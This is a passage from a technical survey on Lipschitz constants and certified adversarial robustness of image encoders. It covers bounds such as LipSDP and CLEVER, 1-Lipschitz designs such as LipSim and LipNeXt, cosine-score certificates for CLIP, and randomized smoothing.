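Part of the loss is recoverable with some algebra. Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, use the fact that ReLU is the average of two simpler functions, t and |t|. Each D is then ½(I + Z), where I is the identity and Z is a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s. Multiplying out the Jacobian of a three-layer network gives the bound

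¼(‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂‖‖W₁‖).

Only the last of the four terms is the full product of norms. The others multiply some matrices together before taking the norm, so misalignment between those matrices can make these terms smaller than the full product. Over 1,000 random three-layer networks, the four-term bound averaged 0.67 of the product, and a search over all on–off patterns lowered the average to 0.45. The computation needed for both grows quickly, since the number of terms doubles with each extra layer and the number of patterns doubles with each extra unit.

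### Bounds and measurements for AlexNet and GoogleNet

The best-known comparison on full-sized image networks is *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018). It studied two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper GoogleNet, using the output of the last convolutional layer as the embedding. Multiplying the layer constants gave bounds of 2.51 × 10³ for AlexNet and 9.67 × 10¹² for GoogleNet. For a million random pairs of ImageNet photographs, Zou, Balan and Singh then divided the distance between the embeddings by the distance between the images. The largest ratios were 7.32 × 10⁻³ for AlexNet and 4.84 × 10⁻² for GoogleNet. The bound is therefore about 340,000 times the largest observed ratio for AlexNet and about 2 × 10¹⁴ times for GoogleNet.

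Zou and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, the previous layers may not be able to produce the signal that a layer would stretch most. Second, ReLU and max-pooling tend to bring points closer together. For example, ReLU maps both −3 and −1 to 0, and max-pooling maps both (5, 1) and (5, 4) to 5. To isolate the effect of ReLU, the researchers removed it from both networks and repeated the sampling. The largest ratio rose about 12-fold for AlexNet, to 9.08 × 10⁻², and about 23,000-fold for GoogleNet, to 1.10 × 10³.

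However, the sampled ratios are only lower bounds on the constants, because a million pairs can easily miss the one with the largest ratio. Zou and colleagues calculated the largest singular value of AlexNet's Jacobian at each of 500 photographs. The highest was 1.44, about 200 times the largest ratio between photographs. AlexNet's true constant is therefore between 1.44 and 2,510, while GoogleNet's is between 0.0484 and 9.67 × 10¹². Zou and colleagues believe that 1.44 is nearly exact for AlexNet, since 50 images of a single class gave a similar range of values. This is some evidence, but it can't rule out a steeper region elsewhere.

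Pairs of photographs give such low ratios because they are far apart. Zou and colleagues found that the direction of greatest stretch varies a lot from one image to the next, and that the stretch is greatest for very small steps. The path between two unrelated photographs crosses many regions, and in most of them the encoder stretches the path's direction very little. This is similar to the function with one steep interval, although an attacker can choose to stay where the slope is high.

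Even a deliberate search can miss the steepest slope. In the ten-layer network from the table, simulated annealing, a standard optimisation method, found a slope of only 5.77, while the grid search found 17.1. That network had only two input dimensions, compared with about 150,000 for an ordinary colour image.

### Exact computation

Calculating the constant exactly would be better but is infeasible in general. For a network with two linear layers, the constant is the largest spectral norm of W₂DW₁ over all the on–off patterns D that some input produces. There are up to about a million patterns with 20 hidden units and up to 1.3 × 10³⁰ with 100.

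Scaman and Virmaux proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find the exact Lipschitz constant of every two-layer ReLU network in polynomial time. They showed how to choose the weights so that the stretch factor is a convex quadratic function of the activation pattern. Finding the Lipschitz constant then means maximising that function over a hypercube, which is a known NP-hard problem.

The theorem concerns computing the constant exactly in the worst case. It doesn't rule out good upper bounds, and the constant is easy to compute for some networks. If all the weights are non-negative, it equals the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices, because a large enough positive input activates every unit that affects the output. Trained encoders have weights of both signs, so in practice researchers choose between guaranteed bounds that are slow to compute and faster estimates without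 a guarantee.

### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP, from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, gives a guaranteed upper bound that takes account of how layers interact. Suppose the value entering a ReLU changes by a and the value leaving it changes by b. The output moves in the same direction as the input and no further, so b(a − b) is never negative. LipSDP gives each unit i a non-negative weight λᵢ and looks for the smallest ρ such that

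‖Δf‖² + 2 Σ λᵢbᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

holds for every input change Δx and every choice of the b's, where Δf is the resulting change in the output. In a real network the sum can't be negative, so ‖Δf‖² is at most ρ‖Δx‖² and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound. Finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem for which standard software can find the global minimum. A faster but looser version, LipSDP-Layer, uses the same λ for every unit in a layer.

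LipSDP can still overestimate the Lipschitz constant. For example, the small network f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but LipSDP and the product of norms both give 2. The two ReLUs are never active at the same time, since x and −x can't both be positive. LipSDP uses only the constraint that each ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so its bound must also cover the case where both slopes are 1.

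In the original tests, on networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, LipSDP's bounds were tighter than those from SeqLip and from Combettes and Pesquet's method. They came close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices. Fazlyab and colleagues regard that norm as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so they conclude that LipSDP is almost exact. For ReLU networks, however, the norm can exceed the true constant, as it does in the example above, where it is 2. No method that uses only the limits on the activation's slope can give a bound below this norm, because those limits also allow units that pass their input on unchanged. The tests therefore show that LipSDP's bounds are close to the best that such a method can give, though the true constants may be lower.

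LipSDP's running time rises steeply with network size. With one hidden layer, it took 5 seconds for 500 units and 735 seconds for 3,000. The largest network in the 2019 tests, with 50,000 hidden units in 500 layers, took about 12 minutes, but only because the researchers split it into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. Multiplying the bounds brings back some of the looseness that LipSDP was designed to avoid.

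*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) speeds up LipSDP without losing accuracy by splitting its one large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which helps most with deep networks. But *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP methods as still much less scalable than multiplying norms. Fazlyab and colleagues formulate LipSDP for fully connected networks, so users have to unroll a convolutional network into that form, and attention needs a separate analysis.

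### Local bounds and extreme-value estimates

Certifying one image only requires a bound on how much the encoder stretches perturbations around that image. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (Avant and Morgansen, 2020) computes such a bound by finding units that can't turn on. Suppose a unit's value before ReLU is −3 and its row of weights has length 2. An input change shorter than 1.5 can't raise the value above zero, so the unit keeps outputting zero and its row can be left out of the weight matrix. The spectral norm of the remaining rows bounds the layer's stretch for perturbations of that size. Multiplying this norm by the size of the perturbation gives a limit on the change entering the next layer, where the same procedure applies.

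The result is a guaranteed bound on how far the output can move from its value at the original image. In Avant and Morgansen's tests on AlexNet and two smaller networks, the bound was well below the product of norms for small perturbations but grew with the size of the perturbation. When the input can change more, fewer units are certain to stay off, so the bound for each layer eventually returns to the ordinary spectral norm. For one image, the calculation took 2 seconds on an MNIST network and 72 minutes on AlexNet. Avant and Morgansen expect the bounds to be too conservative for deep networks because the method still multiplies the layers' constants.

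CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), gives up the guarantee so that it can handle larger networks. It starts from the margin g(x), the score of the predicted class minus that of another class. It samples batches of random points within a distance R of the image, calculates the length of g's gradient at each point and keeps the largest value in each batch. CLEVER then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima with an upper limit, to these values and uses the fitted distribution's upper limit to estimate g's local Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score is the margin at the image divided by this estimate, capped at R.

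Random sampling is less of a handicap for CLEVER than for tests with random noise, because the gradient gives the steepest direction at each sampled point. CLEVER can still miss a small region where the gradient is unusually large, which makes the estimated constant too low and the estimated safe radius too large. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that sampled gradients don't guarantee an upper bound. A CLEVER score is therefore an estimate of robustness, not a certified radius.

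The method needs only gradients, which take little compute even for large networks. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies it to a 121-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The paper also adapts the method to networks that first process the image with a non-differentiable step. Such a step can hide the gradients, so the paper replaces it with a differentiable approximation when calculating them.

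### Directions and collisions in a vision transformer

More recent evidence about typical and worst-case stretch comes from a much larger encoder, the image encoder of ImageBind, which Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) studied in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*. ImageBind embeds several kinds of data in one space. Its image encoder is a CLIP-type vision transformer with 630 million parameters that maps 150,528 pixel values to an embedding of 1,024 numbers.

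They measured local directional Lipschitz constants. For an image x and a direction v of length 1, this is the smallest L for which

‖f(x + βv) − f(x + αv)‖ ≤ L|β − α|

holds for all small steps α and β. It is the greatest stretch along one line through the image, while the ordinary local constant takes in every direction.

The values along directions found by gradient-based optimisation were about 100 times as large as those along random directions and about 10,000 times as large as those along directions that the Jacobian maps to zero. If the encoder stretched 1,024 directions equally, the difference in dimension between input and embedding would make the value along the worst direction only about 12 times as large as the value along a random one. The factor of 100 therefore implies that the encoder stretches a few directions much more than the others, and the singular values that the researchers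 calculated for one image show the same pattern.

They also made very different images share almost the same embedding. They used gradient descent to adjust one photograph's pixels so that its embedding moved closer to a target photograph's. After about 3,000 to 25,000 steps, depending on the step size, the embeddings nearly matched, but the altered photograph looked the same as before. ImageBind then put it in the target's class. Altered photographs of cats were classified as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. Pictures of a church, golf carts and a cauliflower all received nearly the same embedding as a picture of a boy with a fish.

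The researchers altered a cat photograph so that its embedding almost coincides with that of a dog photograph. The two images are far apart in pixels, so the ratio of output distance to input distance is close to zero. The altered photograph is very close in pixels to the original cat, but their embeddings are far apart, so that ratio is large. A Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the second ratio, but it doesn't show how small the first one is. Salman and colleagues similarly note that a bound on the rate of change may not be enough to understand how a model treats typical inputs.

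This isn't reassuring about security, because the method worked on every image tested and on several other vision transformers. The sensitive directions therefore aren't confined to a few odd inputs, and they are rare only in that a random change is unlikely to point along them. Each match involved at least one altered image, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary photographs of different things often share an embedding.

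### "Larger than the pixel change" depends on units

An encoder's Lipschitz constant depends on how one measures changes in the input and the output, so a constant of 1 does not reliably separate encoders that amplify changes from encoders that shrink them.

Suppose an attack changes every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 and reverses the direction of its unit-length embedding. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the input moves by about 6.1 in ℓ2, as in the earlier linear example. The embedding moves by 2, the largest distance possible, but the ratio is still only 0.33, so the encoder has shrunk the change to about a third of its size.

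Relative changes give the opposite impression. If the image has a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, its ℓ2 length is about 194, and the attack changes it by about 3%. The embedding has length 1 and changes by 200%, about 64 times the relative change in the image. The ratio also depends on the norms and the pixel scale. With ℓ∞ on the input and ℓ2 on the output, the same attack gives a ratio of 2 ÷ (4/255), or 127.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and both norms are ℓ2, the ratio is 0.0013.

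The AlexNet figures from Zou and colleagues have the same ambiguity because they use pixel values from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the local constant of 1.44 becomes 367, and the largest ratio between photographs rises from 0.00732 to 1.87, even though the network and photographs are the same. A constant above 1 therefore doesn't establish that an encoder meaningfully amplifies changes. An encoder can also be unsafe when its constant is below 1, since a ratio of 0.33 was enough to reverse the embedding.

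### The margin divided by the constant

A constant becomes meaningful when one compares it with the distance the output has to move before the decision changes. Fazlyab and colleagues give the formula for a classifier that picks the highest score. If M is the margin between the top score and the runner-up, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores, then no input change shorter than

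M / (√2 L)

can change the decision. The √2 appears because a movement of length t can lower the top score by t/√2 and raise the runner-up by the same amount, which closes the gap by √2 t.

As with the toy encoder earlier, rescaling the output changes L but not the certified radius. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, as CLIP does with its factor α, scales M and L by that number and leaves every decision unchanged.

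Changing the pixel scale doesn't affect the comparison either, as long as the perturbation uses the same scale. Going from 0–1 to 0–255 divides the Lipschitz constant L by 255 and multiplies both the certified radius and the length of every perturbation by 255.

This ratio can be informative when the bound is tight. In MNIST tests by Fazlyab and colleagues, networks trained to resist attacks had smaller LipSDP bounds than ordinarily trained networks of similar accuracy. A smaller bound alone could have reflected smaller scores, so they combined the bounds with the margins on individual test images and obtained useful certified radii for the robustly trained networks. The tightness of the bound can greatly affect the radius. For the same safe distance in AlexNet's embedding space, a constant of 1.44 would give a certified radius about 1,700 times as large as the product bound of 2,510 does.

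## The case for building encoders with a fixed bound

Bounds computed after training are either loose, like the product of layer norms, or slow to compute, like LipSDP's. For this reason, *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, a 2023 paper, argues that certifying a network usually requires training it for that purpose. One way is to build the encoder from layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, whatever their weights. By the product rule, the whole encoder is then 1-Lipschitz, however many layers it has.

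Measuring an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant more accurately wouldn't achieve the same thing as building in a fixed bound, because ordinary training does little to keep decision boundaries away from images. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around an image from CIFAR-10. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, which was enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

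### Making a layer 1-Lipschitz

The simplest method is spectral normalisation, which divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm. It turns the toy encoder diag(3, 0.5) into diag(1, 1/6).

Rescaling a trained network to lower its Lipschitz constant doesn't make it more robust, because the margins shrink by the same factor. The constraint has to be in place during training so that the network learns to separate the classes despite it.

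Even then, normalisation can waste much of a layer's capacity, because it guarantees that inputs keep their full size only in the direction that the matrix stretches most. Ten layers of diag(1, 1/6) leave the first coordinate unchanged and shrink the second by a factor of about 60 million. Later layers can't restore the second coordinate, since none of them may stretch anything, so the information it carried about the image is effectively lost.

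Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. All their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound of 1 is exact for the linear layers.

One way to get such matrices is to penalize any difference between WᵀW and the identity during training. This makes the weights close to orthogonal, but the Lipschitz constant may still exceed 1. Another way is to compute W from an unconstrained matrix θ with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as exp(θ − θᵀ). In two dimensions, this formula gives a rotation by an angle that depends on θ, so W remains a rotation however gradient descent changes θ. For a convolution, the same formula can be applied to the separate matrix for each spatial frequency, which requires Fourier transforms in every layer.

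The choice of activation matters too. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it maps all negative values to zero, so differences between them are lost. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), which both have norm √2. Dividing both by √2 to meet the constraint gives |x|/2, which uses only half of the permitted slope. GroupSort, an activation designed for 1-Lipschitz networks, sorts the values within small groups, so that (1, 5) becomes (5, 1). Sorting only rearranges values, so gradients keep their norm when they are backpropagated through it.

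ReLU can also work without this loss in a suitable residual layer. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) computes

x − 2WD⁻¹ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where D is a diagonal matrix calculated from W. For a single number with b = 0 and a positive weight, this is x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has the full slope. In general, D ensures that the subtracted term's Jacobian has eigenvalues between 0 and 2. Subtracting them from 1 leaves values between −1 and 1, so the layer can't stretch anything.

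If an encoder has N branches that are each 1-Lipschitz, concatenating their outputs can give a constant of √N. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which builds 1-Lipschitz networks that label every pixel, therefore divides concatenated outputs by √N.

Instead of constraining each layer, one can constrain the whole network with a condition like LipSDP's. ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, rewrite that condition so that it is convex in a transformed set of weights, then train the network to reduce both its errors and its Lipschitz bound. The bound can account for interactions between layers, but the computation for each semidefinite step grows with the cube of the number of activations. For larger networks, they split the condition into one per layer. The best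 value for each layer is then its squared spectral norm, so the bound leaves out the interactions that made LipSDP tighter.

All these guarantees can also fail if software underestimates a layer's spectral norm. Software often estimates the norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. An estimate of 2.9 for a norm of 3 inflates the radius by about 3%, and ten such layers inflate it by about 40%. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above. They also describe a test in which a well-known certifier reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as certified at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than that percentage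 allows.

### From a margin to a radius

When the Lipschitz constant L is known, the formula from Fazlyab and colleagues gives a certified radius of M/(√2 L), where M is the winning class's margin over the runner-up. The margin is the dot product of the scores with a vector that has 1 for the winning class, −1 for the runner-up and zeros elsewhere, and √2 is the length of that vector.

Luo and colleagues state the certificate for other norms, measuring inputs and scores in the same norm. With ℓ∞ for both, the √2 becomes 2 because an input change δ can lower one score by L‖δ‖ and raise the other by the same amount.

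The formula also gives a target for training, since certifying an image at radius ε requires the network to give the correct class a margin above √2 Lε. A hinge loss penalises only the training images whose margin is below this target. Without a loss that encourages large margins, a 1-Lipschitz network may produce valid certificates that are too small to be useful.

### Cosine scores against fixed texts

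CLIP's scores allow a more specific certificate. Schlarmann and colleagues note that once the class prompts are fixed, the image encoder alone determines the classifier. Therefore, only the image encoder needs a Lipschitz bound.

Write z for the image embedding and t_y and t_j for the embeddings of the winning text and another text, all of length 1. The gap between the two cosine scores is

g = z · (t_y − t_j).

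If the image embedding changes by Δ, the gap changes by Δ · (t_y − t_j), which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can't be below −‖Δ‖ ‖t_y − t_j‖. The winning text therefore stays ahead as long as

‖Δ‖ < g / ‖t_y − t_j‖.

The same argument holds with the distance between the two text embeddings in place of √2. When the text embeddings are similar, moving the image embedding changes both scores by almost the same amount, so the image embedding can move further for the same gap between the scores.

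Suppose the gap is 0.05 and the two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or about 0.632, so the image embedding can move by 0.05/0.632, or about 0.079. If the encoder has L = 1, the certified input radius is 0.079. If L = 10, it is 0.0079. A perturbation of size 0.079, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by only about a twentieth of one of the 255 steps.

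A class other than the runner-up can limit the radius. Suppose a third text scores 0.06 below the winner and has a similarity of only 0.2 to the winning text. The distance between these two texts is then 1.265 and the tolerance is 0.047, so the third text limits the radius even though it scores lower than the runner-up. To certify the image, one has to calculate the tolerance for every class and take the smallest.

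The calculation assumes that the changed embedding z + Δ enters the dot product without being rescaled to length 1. CLIP does rescale its embeddings. Rescaling divides all the scores by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which score is highest, but it does affect which constant to use. If the raw embedding has length 10, the tolerance for raw movement is 0.79, and a raw constant of 10 gives an input radius of 0.079, not 0.0079.

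If embeddings have length 1, the certified radius is also limited. The gap g can't exceed the distance between the two text embeddings, which is at most 2, so the tolerance is at most 1 and the certified radius at most 1/L. For a 1-Lipschitz encoder, the largest ℓ2 radius this certificate can give is 1, but changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 6.1.

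### LipSim, a 1-Lipschitz copy of a similarity model

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, used this kind of certificate for comparisons between images. They started from DreamSim, which measures how similar two pictures look by the cosine between their embeddings. DreamSim joins the embeddings of three vision transformers, one of which is CLIP's. Each example in the test data, called NIGHT, has a reference image, two variations of it and a human judgement of which variation is closer. A model's score is the percentage of examples on which it matches the human judgement.

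LipSim's encoder has 20 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers, all of the SLL type. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained it by distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The student learned to match DreamSim's embeddings of ImageNet photographs, without using the labels. To make it rely less on colour, they also trained it to give copies with altered colours nearly the same embeddings as the originals. They then fine-tuned it on NIGHT using a hinge loss with a target margin of up to 0.5, compared with 0.05 for DreamSim.

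Because rescaling amplifies changes to short embeddings, LipSim instead projects the embedding onto the ball of radius 1. The projection shortens vectors longer than 1 and leaves the others unchanged, and it never moves two points further apart. The certificate requires an embedding of length exactly 1, so the network adds a fixed vector to make short embeddings less likely. LipSim gives no answer if the length before projection is still below 1, which never happened on NIGHT.

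LipSim's certified radius is the gap between the two similarity scores divided by the distance between the embeddings of the two variations. Ghazanfari and colleagues point out that this improves on the general margin formula, which gives only half the gap. For the gap of 0.05 in the CLIP example, the general formula gives 0.025, about a third of the 0.079 found above.

The table shows agreement with human judgements when an attacker changes the reference image, with the size of the change in ℓ2.

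| Model | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

LipSim's certified scores are much lower than its agreement on clean images. The version with 85.6% clean agreement had certified scores of 62.9% at a radius of 36/255 (0.14), 35.4% at 72/255 and 11.2% at 108/255 (0.42). A higher target margin in the hinge loss reduced clean agreement to 82.9% and raised the three certified scores to 66.4%, 44.9% and 23.5%. Always choosing the first variation would give a certified score of about 50% at any radius, if the order of the variations is random. LipSim's guarantee therefore has some practical value at 0.14 but little at 0.42.

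The gap between the two kinds of score could mean that the certificates are conservative, that the attacks missed some effective perturbations, or both. The measured movement of the embedding, at least, agrees with the guarantee. Ghazanfari and colleagues also attacked the encoders directly with changes of size 1. For changes of that size, the cosine distance between the original and attacked images can't exceed 0.5 under any 1-Lipschitz encoder with unit-length embeddings, whatever the attack. LipSim's distance stayed close to zero, while DreamSim's averaged about 0.6.

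### LipNeXt and billion-parameter networks

Until recently, most 1-Lipschitz networks had at most a few tens of millions of parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) attribute this largely to the computation needed to keep the weights orthogonal. They present a design that they trained with 1 and 2 billion parameters.

LipNeXt optimises its weights directly on the manifold of orthogonal matrices, rather than computing them from an unconstrained matrix. At each step, the optimiser converts the gradient into a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A and replaces the weights W with W exp(A). Since W and exp(A) are both orthogonal, the new weights are too.

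Computing a matrix exponential exp(A) takes a lot of computation, but large networks train with small steps, so A is small and the first few terms of the power series are enough. When A is smallest, LipNeXt's optimiser uses only I + A + A²/2. The errors from omitting the other terms accumulate, so the optimiser replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the data. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt also trains with low-precision numbers, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

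The other change replaces convolutions with shifts. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore moves a sixteenth of its channels by one position in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shift, so successive layers shift different combinations. Without any shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer relate neighbouring parts of the image.

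LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Every operation in a block then preserves the length of very small changes, except where an absolute value is taken at exactly zero. The ImageBind encoder, by contrast, stretches a few directions far more than the others. LipNeXt's blocks still have no positive lower bound on expansion, since 3 and −3 have the same absolute value.

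The table shows the results on ImageNet. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier convolutional networks with Lipschitz bounds. Each radius has its own clean accuracy because Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for the two radii.

| Model | Parameters | Clean (for 36/255) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (for 1) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
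| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, extra generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The improvement at radius 1 is substantial. At 36/255, the larger LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points when both train on ImageNet alone, but by only half a point when BRONet also trains on synthetic images. The gain in efficiency is clearer, since the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, while BRONet took 10.5 minutes with less than a tenth of the parameters.

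### The cost in accuracy

The main objection to fixed bounds is that they make encoders less accurate on unperturbed inputs. LipSim agrees with human judgments of image similarity about 11 percentage points less often than DreamSim. The best LipNeXt model, trained on ImageNet labels, classifies 57.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly, while CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, given only the class names, reached 74.9% in tests by Schlarmann and colleagues.

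In principle, rescaling a network's scores can bring its Lipschitz constant down to 1 without changing any decision. For a two-class problem, the score can be the distance from an image to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz however intricate the boundary is, and its absolute value is the exact radius within which no perturbation changes the decision. A 1-Lipschitz classifier could therefore be as accurate as any other and still certify the full safe radius around each image.

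In practice, training for large margins is what lowers accuracy. Both 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt models are 1-Lipschitz, but training for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. Designers can control how much accuracy they lose by setting the temperature, which divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. With two classes and a margin of 0.1, a temperature of 0.01 gives the correct class a probability of 99.995%, so further training does little to increase the margin. A temperature of 1 gives it 52.5%, so training continues to increase the margin. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* uses a similar scale factor to choose between accuracy and robustness.

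Overlap between classes is unlikely to explain why LipNeXt certifies only 22.4% of images at radius ε = 1. The cause is more likely to be the architecture, the training method or the amount of data. Some of this trade-off would be unavoidable if images of different classes were very close together, because two such images can't both be correctly classified and certified at radius ε if they are less than 2ε apart. For ε = 1 and a 224 × 224 image, a distance of 2 means that the typical pixel value differs by about 1.3 of the 255 steps, and photographs of different things are hardly ever that similar.

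Theory is of limited help in choosing between these. Brau and colleagues review proofs that some 1-Lipschitz designs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. One proof covers GroupSort networks, but it uses ℓ∞ constraints and doesn't carry over directly to ℓ2. Another, from 2025, covers residual networks with ReLU. Both apply only to functions with a single output, such as the signed distance to a boundary. It is unknown whether a similar result holds for vector outputs, which encoders produce. The proofs also establish only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

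Scaling has produced encouraging but mixed results. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made each layer of a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide, which raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width added only half a percentage point of clean accuracy and slightly reduced certified accuracy. On the full dataset, doubling the parameters from 1 to 2 billion added about one point to both clean and certified accuracy.

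Larger networks also need more data. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to overfitting on a small dataset. A still larger version, trained with added generated images, reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at the same radius. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy, but doubt that this can continue indefinitely.

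### No 1-Lipschitz CLIP yet

The original CLIP was trained on 400 million image–caption pairs, according to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024). As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a 1-Lipschitz encoder trained on image–text data at that scale. Hu and colleagues leave training LipNeXt on large image–text datasets to future work. In a conference tutorial, Delattre and Cao (2025) list robustness across several kinds of input among the field's open problems.

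Model size is no longer the obstacle, since LipNeXt is larger than ImageBind's 630-million-parameter image encoder. The gap in training data is much larger, as ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images would have to double about eight times to reach CLIP's 400 million. If each doubling added 5 points of certified accuracy, as on CIFAR-10, the total gain would be about 40 points, but there is no evidence that this rate carries over to web images with noisy captions.

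LipSim suggests an easier route: training a 1-Lipschitz student to reproduce CLIP's image embeddings and keeping the original text encoder. Ghazanfari and colleagues distilled an image encoder from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The distilled encoder agreed with people on 81.3% of the NIGHT comparisons, with a certified score of 64.8% at 36/255. But they tested their encoders on comparing and retrieving images, not on matching images with text. The cosine certificate would apply to such a student, but its usefulness would depend on how much of the gap between competing captions the distillation preserved.

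Anyone certifying CLIP today has to work with an encoder that has no built-in Lipschitz bound. Its transformer versions use attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant unless designers modify it. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) instead certifies CLIP classifiers by averaging their decisions over random noise added to the input.

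## The case for smoothing an existing encoder with noise

Randomized smoothing gives a Lipschitz bound to an encoder that has none, without changing the encoder's weights. This makes it attractive for CLIP and its successors, which are expensive to retrain. The user adds different random noise to many copies of an image, embeds each copy and averages the embeddings. The average changes slowly as the image changes, even if the encoder's own output changes sharply.

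### Why the average changes slowly

Suppose the encoder f outputs embeddings of length 1, and ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. The smoothed encoder is

g(x) = E[f(x + ξ)],

where E is the average over all possible noise. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and the clouds of two nearby images largely overlap. On the overlap, f contributes the same to both averages. Only the rest of the clouds can make the averages differ, and its effect is limited because no embedding is longer than 1.

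To turn this into a constant, move x a small distance in a direction u of length 1. Moving x has the same effect as moving the centre of the noise, so one can differentiate the Gaussian density and never has to differentiate f. For any output direction v of length 1, the rate of change of v · g(x) is

E[(v · f(x + ξ)) (ξ · u)] / σ².

The first factor always lies between −1 and 1, so the expression is at most E|ξ · u| / σ². The number ξ · u is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and its average absolute value is σ√(2/π). The smoothed encoder's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most

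√(2/π) / σ ≈ 0.80/σ.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) proved this bound for embeddings. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues note that the obvious extension of an earlier proof for classifiers introduces the length of a whole noise vector, which grows with the dimension. Treating one output direction at a time, as above, avoids this problem.

The bound is about 3.2 at σ = 0.25 and 1.6 at σ = 0.5. It drops below 1 only when σ exceeds 0.80, which is most of the pixel range from 0 to 1. A bound above 1 can still certify robustness to small perturbations. In the earlier CLIP example, the image embedding could move by 0.079 before another text matched it better. If the smoothed embedding has the same tolerance, a constant of 3.2 gives a certified input radius of 0.025.

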